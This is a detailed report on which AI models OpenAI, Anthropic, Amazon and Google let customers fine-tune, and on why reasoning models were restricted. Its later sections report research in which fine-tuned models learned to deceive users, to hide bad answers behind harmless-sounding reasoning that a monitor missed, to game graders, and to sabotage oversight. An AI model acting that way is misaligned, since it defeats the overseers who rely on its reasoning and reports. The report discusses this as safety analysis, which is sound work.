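OpenAI first widened access with a small model, GPT-4o mini. On 23 July 2024, five days after the model's release, OpenAI let customers in usage tiers 4 and 5 fine-tune it and said it would gradually add the other tiers, according to a company post reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI Introduces Fine-Tuning for GPT-4o Mini*. The tiers are account levels that also determine how much a customer may use the service. Customers in lower tiers who tried to start a fine-tuning job got an error message. In the forum thread *Error creating job*, users said that reaching tier 4 required $250 in payments and at least 14 days since the first payment.

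This limit differed from the GPT-4 application form because customers could get past it by spending money and waiting. It didn't last long. A forum notice, *OpenAI Expands GPT-4o Mini Fine-Tuning Access*, reported that all five paid tiers could use the feature, and OpenAI confirmed this by 20 August.

GPT-4o had been in the experimental programme alongside GPT-4. On 20 August, OpenAI moved fine-tuning of one version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to general availability and opened it to developers on every paid usage tier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Let Companies Customize Its Most Powerful AI Model* (2024) reported that fine-tuning hadn't been available for GPT-4o or GPT-4 before, but customers in the experimental programme already had access.

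OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) also offered every organisation a million free training tokens a day until 23 September, normally worth $25. It reported results from two of the "trusted partners" that had tested the feature over the previous couple of months. Cosine's programming assistant, built on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, solved 43.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs. Distyl came first on BIRD-SQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, with 71.83% accuracy.

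Both scores were leading results at the time. Neither came with a score for the same system with the standard GPT-4o, so they don't show how much of the performance was due to fine-tuning. They also appeared on the day of the opening. Before then, the main evidence OpenAI had offered on quality was the SK Telecom project, which concerned a different model.

### What had changed by August 2024

The clearest change was in price. *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*, from OpenAI, gives the rates for the two experimental models, and the other rows come from the company's announcements. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

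| Fine-tuned model | Training | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 2023 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2023 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4, experimental | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| GPT-4o of May 2024, experimental | 45 | 7.50 | 22.50 |
| GPT-4o of August 2024, generally available | 25 | 3.75 | 15 |

If the insurer sorted 10,000 claims a month, with 1,000 tokens in each claim and 10 in each answer, it would pay $459 a month with a fine-tuned GPT-4, $39 with the new GPT-4o, and about $31 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It could move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to a much better model for about $8 more a month.

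OpenAI said fine-tuned GPT-4o was more than 10 times cheaper to run than fine-tuned GPT-4. Input was 12 times cheaper, but output was only 6 times cheaper. The claim is therefore true for the insurer, whose requests are long and answers short, but not for any customer whose input is less than eight times as long as its output.

OpenAI said the new model was also twice as fast as GPT-4 and had higher rate limits (caps on how much a customer can use in a given time). This suggests that limited computing capacity may have been part of the reason OpenAI restricted GPT-4 fine-tuning, though OpenAI never gave that reason. In July 2023, it had said that raising GPT-4's limits would depend on available computing power.

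Quality is harder to judge. In August 2024, OpenAI still warned customers that GPT-4 fine-tuning might need more work to achieve meaningful improvements, almost exactly what it had said nine months earlier, and recommended the newer GPT-4o instead. As far as the published record shows, OpenAI didn't solve the problem with GPT-4, and it didn't publish a comparison showing that GPT-4o responded better to training.

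The only safety check OpenAI mentioned in its August 2023 announcement was the screening of training data. A year later, it said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. It didn't say when the tests had begun, what they had found, or whether they had influenced the decision to open access. Better checks may have been necessary before OpenAI could open access, but there is no public evidence that they caused it to do so.

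High demand alone doesn't explain why OpenAI opened access when it did, because developers had been asking for GPT-4 fine-tuning since 2023 and OpenAI had kept most of them waiting. OpenAI called GPT-4o fine-tuning one of the features developers had requested most, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service.

OpenAI came closest to giving a competitive reason in an interview with Bloomberg. Olivier Godement, who led product work on its developer service, said the company wanted customers to be able to customise its most powerful model easily and directly with OpenAI, rather than turn to an outside service or a weaker product. Bloomberg also mentioned growing competition to sell AI to businesses. Competition therefore probably played some part, although Godement didn't name a rival or say that one had affected the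 timing.

OpenAI opened GPT-4o mini fine-tuning on the day Meta released Llama 3.1, a model that customers could download and fine-tune themselves. *You can now fine-tune OpenAI's latest model*, from the newsletter Superhuman, says this was no coincidence, but its only evidence is the matching date. On 20 August, OpenAI dated its partners' work on GPT-4o fine-tuning to the "past couple of months", so their testing had probably started before Llama 3.1 came out. Meta's release might have affected the launch date, but it's unlikely to be why OpenAI began the project.

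The arrival of a cheaper and faster model best explains the timing. Demand and competition would have been reasons to open GPT-4 as well, yet OpenAI moved only GPT-4o out of the experimental programme. This argument isn't conclusive, because few customers would have wanted to fine-tune the more expensive GPT-4 once GPT-4o was available, so OpenAI may not have bothered to open it.

### GPT-4.1 and the models left out

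GPT-4o fine-tuning covered only text at launch. OpenAI added training on images on 1 October 2024 and preference fine-tuning on 17 December.

OpenAI announced no experimental programme for fine-tuning the GPT-4.1 family. When it released the models on 14 April 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were immediately available for supervised fine-tuning. In *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry developers*, Microsoft promised the same on its own cloud later that week. McKay reports in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that OpenAI added GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three, for all paid tiers on 7 May. Preference fine-tuning followed for the whole family on 4 June.

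Some models in the same line never appeared in these announcements. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-4o fine tuning* (2024) lists GPT-4 among the models available for fine-tuning on 20 August 2024, but not the newer GPT-4 Turbo. In February 2025, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5, which it called its largest and most capable chat model yet. Developers could send prompts to the model, but OpenAI didn't list fine-tuning among the services that supported it. OpenAI announced the model's deprecation the day it released GPT-4.1.

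## Why were reasoning models withheld from supervised fine-tuning?

OpenAI let customers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not for its reasoning models. Customers who wanted to fine-tune a reasoning model had to use reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), which OpenAI offered only for o4-mini outside a few selective programmes. OpenAI has explained what RFT is good for, but not why it withheld SFT. The most likely reason is practical, since a customer's file contains answers, while most of what a reasoning model writes is reasoning that the customer can't see.

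### Which models, and by which method

| Reasoning model | SFT | RFT from OpenAI | RFT from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | no | research programme, from December 2024 | not listed |
| o1 | no | no | not listed |
| o3 | no | no | not listed |
| o4-mini | no | verified organisations, from May 2025 | preview from May 2025, later generally available |
| GPT-5 | no | no | private preview in late 2025, by invitation from May 2026 |

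In mid-2026, OpenAI's developer pages for o1 and o3, the two large o-series models, still listed fine-tuning as "not supported". The page for o4-mini lists it as supported, and OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) names o4-mini as the only model that can use the method. OpenAI could use reinforcement training on more of its models than its customers could. For example, its researchers used it on o3-mini in Wang's experiments on emergent misalignment.

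### The research programme of December 2024

In its launch video for RFT, OpenAI promised that users would be able to fine-tune o1, its largest reasoning model at the time, on their own data with the same reinforcement learning algorithms that had produced the o1 series. However, the published results came from the smaller o1-mini, and OpenAI never opened fine-tuning of full o1 to the public.

Organisations had to apply to join OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning research programme, and TMTPost's *OpenAI Launches Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program on Day Two of Presentation Series* (2024) reports that OpenAI encouraged research institutions, universities and businesses to do so. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* reports that OpenAI wanted applicants with complex tasks that AI could help with, and that it thought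 the method suited law, finance, engineering and insurance. Participants got early access to the service and could give OpenAI feedback before the public release.

The insurer from the earlier examples was therefore in a favoured field, but its task also had to suit the method. OpenAI's *12 Days*, a summary of that month's launches, presents RFT as a way to improve reasoning models on verifiable tasks. In a question-and-answer session on its forum, OpenAI advised developers to choose tasks that a computer could grade and on which human experts would agree. It admitted that this was hard to judge, since developers couldn't see the available graders until the wider launch. OpenAI gave this as general advice and didn't present it as a formal admission test.

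One early participant, a bioinformatician at Berkeley Lab, used data from hundreds of scientific papers to train o1-mini to identify the genes behind rare diseases from patients' symptoms. The Decoder reports that the trained o1-mini beat the standard o1, a larger and more expensive model, and reached up to 45% accuracy on the most generous measure. This suggests that RFT can work well on a narrow task. It doesn't show that RFT works better than SFT on a reasoning model, because none of the three versions compared had been through SFT.

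OpenAI also worked with companies in its Pioneers programme, where its researchers helped them fine-tune reasoning models for their industries.

### o4-mini and the identity check

OpenAI had planned a wider release for early 2025. It came in May, for o4-mini and only for "verified organizations". Sharma announced it on OpenAI's forum in *Fine-tuning updates* and said this was the first time customers could fine-tune an OpenAI reasoning model (apart from participants in the research programme).

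According to Greenblatt (2025), in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, verification required someone on the account to upload photos of their ID and face. His own verification went through immediately. He thought a minimum usage tier might also apply, but an account could reach the highest tier by spending $1,000.

For most companies this is a much lower barrier than an application form. Some developers still objected to it or didn't know about it. In reply to Sharma's announcement, a user who wouldn't provide government ID complained that OpenAI required the same check for access to summaries of its models' reasoning. In the forum thread *Is RFT actually available to the public?*, a user who tried to start a job got an error that o4-mini was an invalid model for reinforcement. Another user suggested that this was because they hadn't completed the identity check.

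Greenblatt found the service slow and limited. Training cost $100 an hour plus the cost of any model used as a grader, and even a top-tier account could run only four jobs a day. His smallest job, with 14 training prompts, took two hours, although he thought the training itself needed about 20 minutes. Customers also couldn't combine supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, so the insurer couldn't first train o4-mini on well-written answers and then use a grader to improve its accuracy.

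Microsoft offered the same training as a public preview in two regions that month, according to *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (davevoutila, 2025). It later made the training generally available, and by April 2026 customers could start o4-mini jobs from 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026).

### GPT-5 by invitation

OpenAI's documentation was confusing about whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, supported fine-tuning. In the forum thread *GPT-5 update Documentation Errors*, a user complained that the pages for GPT-5 and its variants listed fine-tuning as supported when it wasn't. In another thread, *Any news on Function Calling and Structured Outputs for gpt-5-chat*, a different user copied an OpenAI feature table with a "Yes" for GPT-5 fine-tuning and called the table wrong. By 30 April 2026, OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-5*, listed fine-tuning as "Not supported".

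OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for the smaller GPT-5 models either. On 23 October 2026 it will remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, and it names GPT-5 nano as that model's replacement. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano can move to the standard GPT-5 nano, but can't fine-tune it.

Some of Microsoft's customers had more choice. In December 2025, Microsoft was accepting requests to join a private preview of "agentic" RFT for o4-mini and GPT-5, according to *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (AliciaFrame, 2025). Agentic RFT lets the model use the customer's own software tools while it reasons. For example, an insurer's model could look up the claimant's policy before deciding whether to pay, and the training would reinforce sequences of lookups that led to the right decision.

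On 30 May 2026, Microsoft announced that RFT for GPT-5 had reached "gated GA", an invitation-only release. In its documentation as of mid-June, Microsoft told interested customers to contact their account team but gave no criteria for an invitation and no retirement date for GPT-5.

In April, Microsoft advised customers to test their data and grader on o4-mini first, then move to larger models once the training looked healthy. GPT-5 was the only larger OpenAI model on Microsoft's RFT list, so customers who followed this advice might be unable to move beyond o4-mini.

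### What answers alone would teach

If *x* is the insurer's claim, *r* the reasoning that the model writes first and *a* the answer, the probability of a complete response is

*p*(*r*, *a* | *x*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*)

The first factor covers the reasoning, and the second covers the answer that follows from it. The insurer's SFT file contains claims (*x*) and answers (*a*) but no reasoning (*r*), so OpenAI would need some way to handle the missing *r*.

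The training examples could leave the reasoning blank. Training would then make "pay" more likely as an immediate answer, and the model might learn to skip its reasoning on claims. Skipping it would waste the ability that made the model worth choosing over GPT-4.1.

Alternatively, OpenAI could let the model write its own reasoning and train it only on the answer. Suppose the model reasons that a repair invoice looks forged and the claim should go to the fraud team, but the answer in the training file is "pay". Training would push the model to write "pay" after reasoning that argues against paying. Over many such examples, its answers could depend less on its reasoning.

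Reasoning also makes up most of the output. In a sample RFT job log in OpenAI's guide, the model wrote an average of 3,376 tokens per response, of which 3,330 were reasoning. Answers supplied by the customer without reasoning would have covered only about 46 tokens per response, or 1.4% of the total.

RFT avoids the problem because the model generates the reasoning itself. Under the grader described earlier, four attempts at one claim might score 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, for an average of 0.5. In a common form of RFT, training makes the two attempts above the average more likely and the two below it less likely. This adjusts the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, so the insurer never has to see or write *r*.

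Microsoft and OpenAI have both described this advantage. AliciaFrame, writing for Microsoft, says that SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, whereas RFT trains it according to whether its chain of thought leads to a successful outcome. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says that RFT lets a model develop new ways of thinking about a problem instead of copying the style and tone of its training data. Neither company said that SFT had damaged o1 or o4-mini. The claim that it did remains an inference from how the two methods work.

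Some evidence also suggests that the damage isn't inevitable. Chua and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning while they trained it on bad answers, then switched it back on for the tests. The model still reasoned, so answer-only training hadn't taught it to stop, but the content of its reasoning changed and sometimes included plans to deceive the user. Microsoft was selling SFT for Qwen3-32B by December 2025, so it evidently thought some customers could get useful results from using it on a reasoning model.

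A provider could also combine the two methods. It could have the model answer each question in the customer's file several times, keep only the responses that reach the customer's answer, and run SFT on those responses, including their reasoning. This is close to RFT with a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The missing reasoning in customers' files explains why OpenAI didn't offer plain SFT for o4-mini, but it could still have accepted ordinary question-and-answer pairs and generated the reasoning itself, without showing it to the customer.

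### Hidden reasoning and competitors

Customers could solve the problem themselves if they had suitable reasoning to put in the training file, but OpenAI hides its models' raw chain of thought. A claims handler could explain each decision in writing, but the explanation would probably look very different from 3,000 tokens of the model's own working, with its false starts and checks. Training on such explanations could replace a method that works for the model with an imitation of how a person explains a decision afterwards.

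A user in the forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini* said that RFT exists because OpenAI doesn't let customers train on reasoning they have constructed or show them the form that its models use. The user is right about the restrictions, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that they are the reason RFT exists.

If customers could see a model's full reasoning, a rival could collect thousands of questions with the reasoning and answers, and train its own model on them. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought. Only outsiders have applied this reason to fine-tuning, but doing so is reasonable, since an SFT service that worked well would need to show customers the reasoning or manage without it.

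Withholding SFT doesn't remove the risk of copying, though. In principle, a customer could use either SFT or RFT to train a model to show more of its reasoning in the visible answer. With RFT, a grader that rewarded longer, more detailed explanations might be enough. If OpenAI's main worry was copying, it would have to watch for this in RFT jobs too.

OpenAI may also have stood to gain training data from RFT. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* speculated in December 2024 that the service could bring in tasks with checkable answers from many fields, which OpenAI could use to train later reasoning models. Five months later, OpenAI offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets, and Sharma said that the data could help improve future models. That gives the speculation some support, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld SFT, which it could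 have sold alongside RFT.

### Keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring

A chain of thought can contain signs of problems that the final answer conceals, such as a learned tendency to cheat, and a provider that reads the reasoning can catch them. The "bad boy persona" in o3-mini's reasoning was one such sign.

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a customer could make the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to what drives its answers. If every example in the customer's file contained calm, careful reasoning, the model would learn to write that way whatever was driving its answer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the usual grader scores only the output, so nothing directly rewards the model for making its reasoning look good.

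In 2024, OpenAI named monitoring as another reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning. It didn't apply the argument to customers' fine-tuning, so this connection is also an inference. The argument is weaker against answer-only SFT, which doesn't train the reasoning text. But results from Chua and colleagues suggest that even answer-only SFT can make monitoring harder. Their Qwen model often gave harmless-sounding justifications for its bad answers, which a monitor failed to flag.

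RFT also changes the model's reasoning. Microsoft and OpenAI both tell customers to expect the number of reasoning tokens to rise or fall during a job, as the model finds longer or shorter ways to score well. Customers can track the average length but can't read the text, so only the provider could notice if the reasoning became less honest.

### Is reinforcement fine-tuning safer?

One could read OpenAI's policy as a safety measure that allows the safer method and withholds the more dangerous one. In support of this reading, RFT can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, whereas an SFT file can contain harmful answers that the model would never have written. Interconnects also argued that reinforcement on top of a strong model can search "gently" for better behaviour without changing the model's overall performance much.

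The first of these protections is weak. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one harmful request in 1,000, and the service draws eight answers to each prompt. Any one prompt has about a 0.8% chance of producing a harmful answer, but a file of 1,000 such prompts would produce about eight on the first pass. A grader that rewarded those answers could make them more common on the next pass. OpenAI allows up to 50,000 prompts per file. The training method wouldn't stop such a job, so OpenAI would have to rely on screening the file and testing the finished model.

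The claim about gentle changes concerned performance on ordinary tasks and didn't come from a safety test. In the same article, Interconnects reported that its team's reinforcement runs had noticeably changed their models' behaviour, for example by making a model check its work more. RFT also changes the weights, as SFT does, which is why Wang's team could misalign o3-mini using only a bad grader. Their results don't show which method is safer, because they used SFT on GPT-4o and RFT on o3-mini, and the models differ in other ways.

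RFT can also teach a model to cheat even if the customer meant well. Under SFT, a model learns to cheat if somebody puts cheating answers in the training file, but under RFT it can discover a cheat by itself and get rewarded for it. Microsoft gives the example of a model that calls the wrong tool in a form that still passes the grader's pattern check. At the insurer, a grader that looked for an invoice number in each explanation might teach the model to invent one. SFT on cheating answers made GPT-4o more likely to sabotage oversight. Whether cheats learned through RFT have the same effect is an open question, but it would be strange to assume that they're harmless.

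RFT may also be harder to screen. The answers in an SFT file show the unwanted behaviour, whereas an RFT file may contain only harmless questions and correct reference answers, while the grader determines what the model learns. A check limited to the training and test files would miss a grader that gave its highest score to wrong answers. OpenAI would then have to rely on its tests of the finished model, which have the gaps described earlier.

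OpenAI's access rules also suggest that it did not consider RFT the safer product. The announcement that introduced SFT on GPT-4.1 nano limited RFT on o4-mini to verified organisations but mentioned no such condition for SFT. The requirement may have had more to do with the reasoning model than with the method, but either way OpenAI wanted to know more about the people using RFT.

The evidence that RFT suits these models better than SFT is stronger than the evidence that it is safer. Microsoft, however, tells customers not to use RFT for style or tone and recommends prompting or SFT instead, although VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* lists a company's "house style" among the things RFT can teach. If Microsoft is right, an insurer that wanted o4-mini to write letters in its own style had no good way to train it.

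OpenAI hasn't said why it kept o1, o3 and GPT-5 out of RFT. The arguments about hidden reasoning don't explain it, because RFT works without customer-written reasoning and Microsoft was running it on GPT-5. Cost may explain the exclusion of o1, whose standard input price was $15 per million tokens, against $1.10 for o4-mini. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-5, which was priced at $1.25, although prices are only a rough guide to what a model costs to train and run. OpenAI may also have been more cautious about letting customers alter its most capable models, or may not have expected enough demand. By May 2026 it was closing o4-mini training to new customers as well.

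## Which closed models can be fine-tuned only through a cloud provider?

Anthropic, Google and Amazon let customers fine-tune their closed models only through a cloud platform. Anthropic's customers have to use Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells models from several developers. The only Claude model they can fine-tune there is an old one, Claude 3 Haiku. Google offers tuning on its own cloud for its Gemini 2.5 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and since 2026 for some of the smaller Gemini 3 models. Amazon offers it for its own Nova models. OpenAI sold fine-tuning both directly and through Microsoft, but it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, so later customers had to go through Microsoft.

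### Three arrangements

A cloud company may host another developer's model, sell a partner's models under its own terms, or sell models it made itself.

| | Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure | Gemini on Google Cloud, Nova on AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the base model | Anthropic | OpenAI | the cloud company |
| Who holds the tuned weights | AWS | Microsoft | the cloud company |
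| Who receives the training file | AWS | Microsoft | the cloud company |
| Who admits the customer | AWS | Microsoft | the cloud company |
| Can customers go to the developer instead? | no | yes, until OpenAI began closing its service | the developer is the cloud company |

AWS trains a separate copy of the base Claude model for each customer, and only that customer can use it, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*. The training data stays within the customer's AWS environment, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). The insurer from the earlier examples would therefore give its claims file to AWS, not Anthropic.

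This privacy makes safety checks harder. OpenAI tests each customer's model on its own servers before letting the customer use it, and Anthropic can't easily do the same with a copy that only the customer can reach. AWS could run such tests on Anthropic's behalf, but neither company described any when they launched the service.

Microsoft runs its own safety checks on the OpenAI models it sells and sets its own retirement dates for them. It has also promised in its privacy terms that customers' training data isn't available to OpenAI. Because Microsoft decides who gets access, it could invite some customers to use reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) on GPT-5 while OpenAI didn't offer it to anyone.

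Google has no partner to consult about Gemini. The insurer would keep its training file in storage it controls on Google's cloud, and Google's tuning job would read the file from there. Google Cloud puts the finished model in the customer's project and lets the customer supply the key that encrypts it. Withdrawing the key should make the stored model unusable, but the key doesn't let the customer download the weights.

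### Claude 3 Haiku

On 10 July 2024, Anthropic announced a preview of Claude fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock. Customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the family, but not Sonnet or Opus. To get access, they had to contact their AWS account team or submit a support ticket. The service became generally available on 1 November 2024, and customers could then start a fine-tuning job from the Bedrock website. Both the preview and the full release ran only in AWS's Oregon region.

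According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*, a training file must contain between 32 and 10,000 examples, each under 32,000 tokens, so an insurer with 50,000 old claims could use at most a fifth of them. The customer must also buy Provisioned Throughput, which is reserved computing capacity, before using the finished model. This suits a company with steady, heavy traffic, but an insurer that sorts 10,000 short claims a month would pay for capacity that sits idle most of the time.

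Anthropic tested the service on content moderation by fine-tuning Haiku to classify internet forum comments, including insults, threats and explicit content. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, and each query used 85% fewer tokens, probably because the tuned model no longer needed long instructions. Anthropic didn't say how many comments it tested or how it chose them. Sorting short texts into fixed classes also suits fine-tuning especially well, although the insurer's task is much the same.

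The training file for this test presumably contained many insults and threats. A similar file might have failed Microsoft's screening, as the file from Ayala's organisation did.

SK Telecom, which had also worked with OpenAI on a fine-tuned GPT-4, reported that after it fine-tuned Claude Haiku, positive feedback on its support agents' responses rose by 73% and its performance indicators for telecoms tasks improved by 37%. It didn't say whether it had compared the tuned model with the obvious alternative, a larger Claude model with a good prompt.

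Anthropic also claimed that its fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but it didn't describe the technique or publish any measurements. The claim needs evidence because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both became more harmful after training on ordinary helpful answers. It could still be true if, for instance, the service adds examples of refusals to every customer's data, although in the experiment by Qi and colleagues this reversed only part of the increase in harmfulness.

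Bedrock's customers had more control over training than OpenAI's first fine-tuning customers did. They could set the batch size and learning rate and turn on early stopping, which ends a job once results on a separate set of examples stop improving. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early would often have avoided misalignment in open models. But the insurer's separate examples would also be claims, so they would show only how well the model sorts claims, not whether it had become misaligned.

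### Why only the smallest Claude model?

Anthropic didn't say why it left out Sonnet and Opus when it launched the service. It did say that customers might want to fine-tune Haiku because a tuned Haiku could replace the larger models on some tasks and would be faster and cheaper. That is a good reason to start with the smallest model, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had added no other model two years later. Safety, fear of copying, computing cost and lack of demand could each explain that, and the launch announcement contains no evidence for one over the others.

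A few customers may have had more choice. In early 2024, before the preview, AWS experts began helping customers fine-tune "Anthropic's Claude models" with their own data. AWS didn't name the models, so it's unclear whether they included the larger ones.

As a partial substitute for tuning a larger model, AWS also suggested having Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write or improve the training examples for Haiku. The insurer could ask Opus to explain 2,000 past decisions, have its staff correct the explanations, and train Haiku on the results. Haiku would gain some of Opus's skill at that task, but this wouldn't help if Opus did the task badly, which is when a customer would most want to fine-tune Opus.

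At the end of July 2026, AWS listed 15 models for fine-tuning, and Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model among them. Seven of the others were Amazon's own, and seven were versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic had kept releasing newer Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, which Google's cloud started selling on 24 July.

Google Cloud sold access to Claude but didn't let customers fine-tune it. AWS had described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which run to 23 November, announce several new Claude models but no fine-tuning for any of them.

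### Amazon Nova and Nova Forge

In July 2026, AWS listed five Nova models for fine-tuning: Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova Pro, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Canvas, which generates images. AWS offered fine-tuning for all five only in its northern Virginia region. Nova 2 Lite was the only second-generation model on the list, and Nova Pro, from a higher tier, was first-generation. The insurer therefore had to choose between the newest generation and the higher tier.

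Amazon also sells a much deeper form of customisation called Nova Forge, which it announced in December 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the finished model, but a Nova Forge customer can start from a copy that Amazon saved during pre-training (on a very large body of general data), mid-training (on more selected data) or post-training (which teaches the model to behave as an assistant). The customer can also mix its own data with training data that Amazon has selected, which should make the model less likely to lose its general skills. The customised model runs on AWS.

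Press reports at the launch put the price of Nova Forge at $100,000 a year. It suits a company with too much specialised data for a thin layer of corrections on a finished model to absorb. It is clearly not intended for the insurer in the earlier example, which would have paid about $39 a month to run a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Starting earlier also changes the safety problem, because a copy saved before post-training hasn't yet learned most of the finished model's safety behaviour. The customer's training can't damage behaviour that isn't there yet, but the customer has to add it afterwards with whatever data and tools Amazon supplies, so the result depends much more on the customer's own work.

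### Gemini 2.5 Pro could be fine-tuned

At least one company, Google, has let customers fine-tune its flagship model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model in its family, as a stable product on 17 June 2025, and customers went on to run fine-tuned versions of it in their own products. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one customer describes using several in a production service.

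Google used to be more restrictive. In September 2024, Google Cloud's *Tuning API* listed only Gemini 1.0 Pro for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although Google had released Gemini 1.5 Pro that May. Developers can call Gemini through the simpler Gemini API, but according to a copy of Google's programming guide on Mintlify, a documentation site, they can tune it only through Vertex AI. That was the name of Google's cloud AI platform until April 2026, when Google made it part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

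Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, and OpenAI never offered supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for its own reasoning models. Google Cloud says its SFT for Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves out the model's "thinking tokens". Training only on answers could in theory teach the model to skip or ignore its reasoning.

Google seems to know that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can degrade a thinking model's reasoning, because it recommends reinforcement tuning for improving these models "without degrading reasoning quality". It gives no figures, and it sold SFT anyway, leaving customers to judge the results. OpenAI could likewise have offered SFT for o1 and o4-mini with a warning, so the missing reasoning in customers' training files didn't force it to withhold SFT.

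### The wait for Gemini 3

In early 2026, Google planned to shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June but didn't yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model, so customers who had fine-tuned 2.5 Pro couldn't redo that work on a Gemini 3 model. Google Cloud then moved the retirement date for the 2.5 family to 16 October. By May, Google Cloud's *Model versions* gave that date only as the earliest possible one, and warned that new access to tuning closes a month before a model retires.

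Some customers publicly asked for early access to fine-tuning for the newer models. In *Request*, Ollar wrote that his start-up had fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify personalities, and asked whether Gemini 3.1 tuning was available through a preview or an allowlist. Another user in the thread ran fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models for editing Korean documents. Without a date for Gemini 3 tuning, this user expected to start a "painful process" of moving to another company's platform.

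In *Allowlist request*, Dev_Team1 wanted to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, for live interviews. The team had got as far as it could with prompting and had its training file ready, but the Google Cloud website offered only Gemini 2.5 models for tuning. Google's staff told users in both threads to contact their sales representative or try a different forum, but didn't explain how Google chose customers.

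These threads come from only a handful of frustrated customers, and some of the posts about Gemini 2.5 Pro may be from the same person. But they show that the gap mattered because customers whose products depend on a tuned model need time to train and test a replacement before the old one disappears, and they can't start until the provider allows fine-tuning of a newer model.

Google opened the Gemini 3 models to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in stages during 2026. The last column shows the time between each model's general availability (GA) and the GA of SFT for that model.

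| Base model | Model GA | First offer of SFT | SFT GA | Wait for SFT GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 May | 20 May, limited preview | 19 October | 165 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 22 June, public preview | 19 October | 153 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July | 19 October | 19 October | 90 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 20 November | 20 November | 79 days |

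On 22 June, Google also opened the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview to the public, so the limited stage, which customers had asked to join, lasted about a month. The finished product took longer to arrive, but that wait shortened with each model, perhaps because Google could reuse the system it had built for the first ones.

The finished service for the first three models arrived three days after the earliest date Google might have retired Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google had retired it then, customers unwilling to rely on a preview would have had no replacement ready. But Google Cloud's *Google models* still listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as generally available on 30 November.

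All four newer models come from Google's smaller, cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines. Their results may still be as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, since small models improve from one generation to the next. Google's marketing describes Gemini 3.5 Flash as having "near-Pro intelligence" and as matching its Pro models at coding, but the editor of Korean documents would have to test it on Korean documents.

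In another thread, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer asked whether a tuned model would stop working when Google retired the base model, but nobody answered. Like OpenAI's fine-tuned models, a tuned Gemini model can't run without its base model.

The newer service suited European customers better than Claude on Bedrock did. During the preview, Google ran tuning jobs in Iowa and the Netherlands. From October, customers could train and run models within the United States or the European Union, so an insurer that had to keep its claims data in Europe could use Gemini 3.5 Flash.

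### Reinforcement tuning on Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google opened a public preview of reinforcement tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash on 15 June 2026, a week before it made supervised fine-tuning of the same model publicly available. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that supported reinforcement tuning at launch, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The guide listed only the Iowa region for training, although the release notes had also listed the Netherlands.

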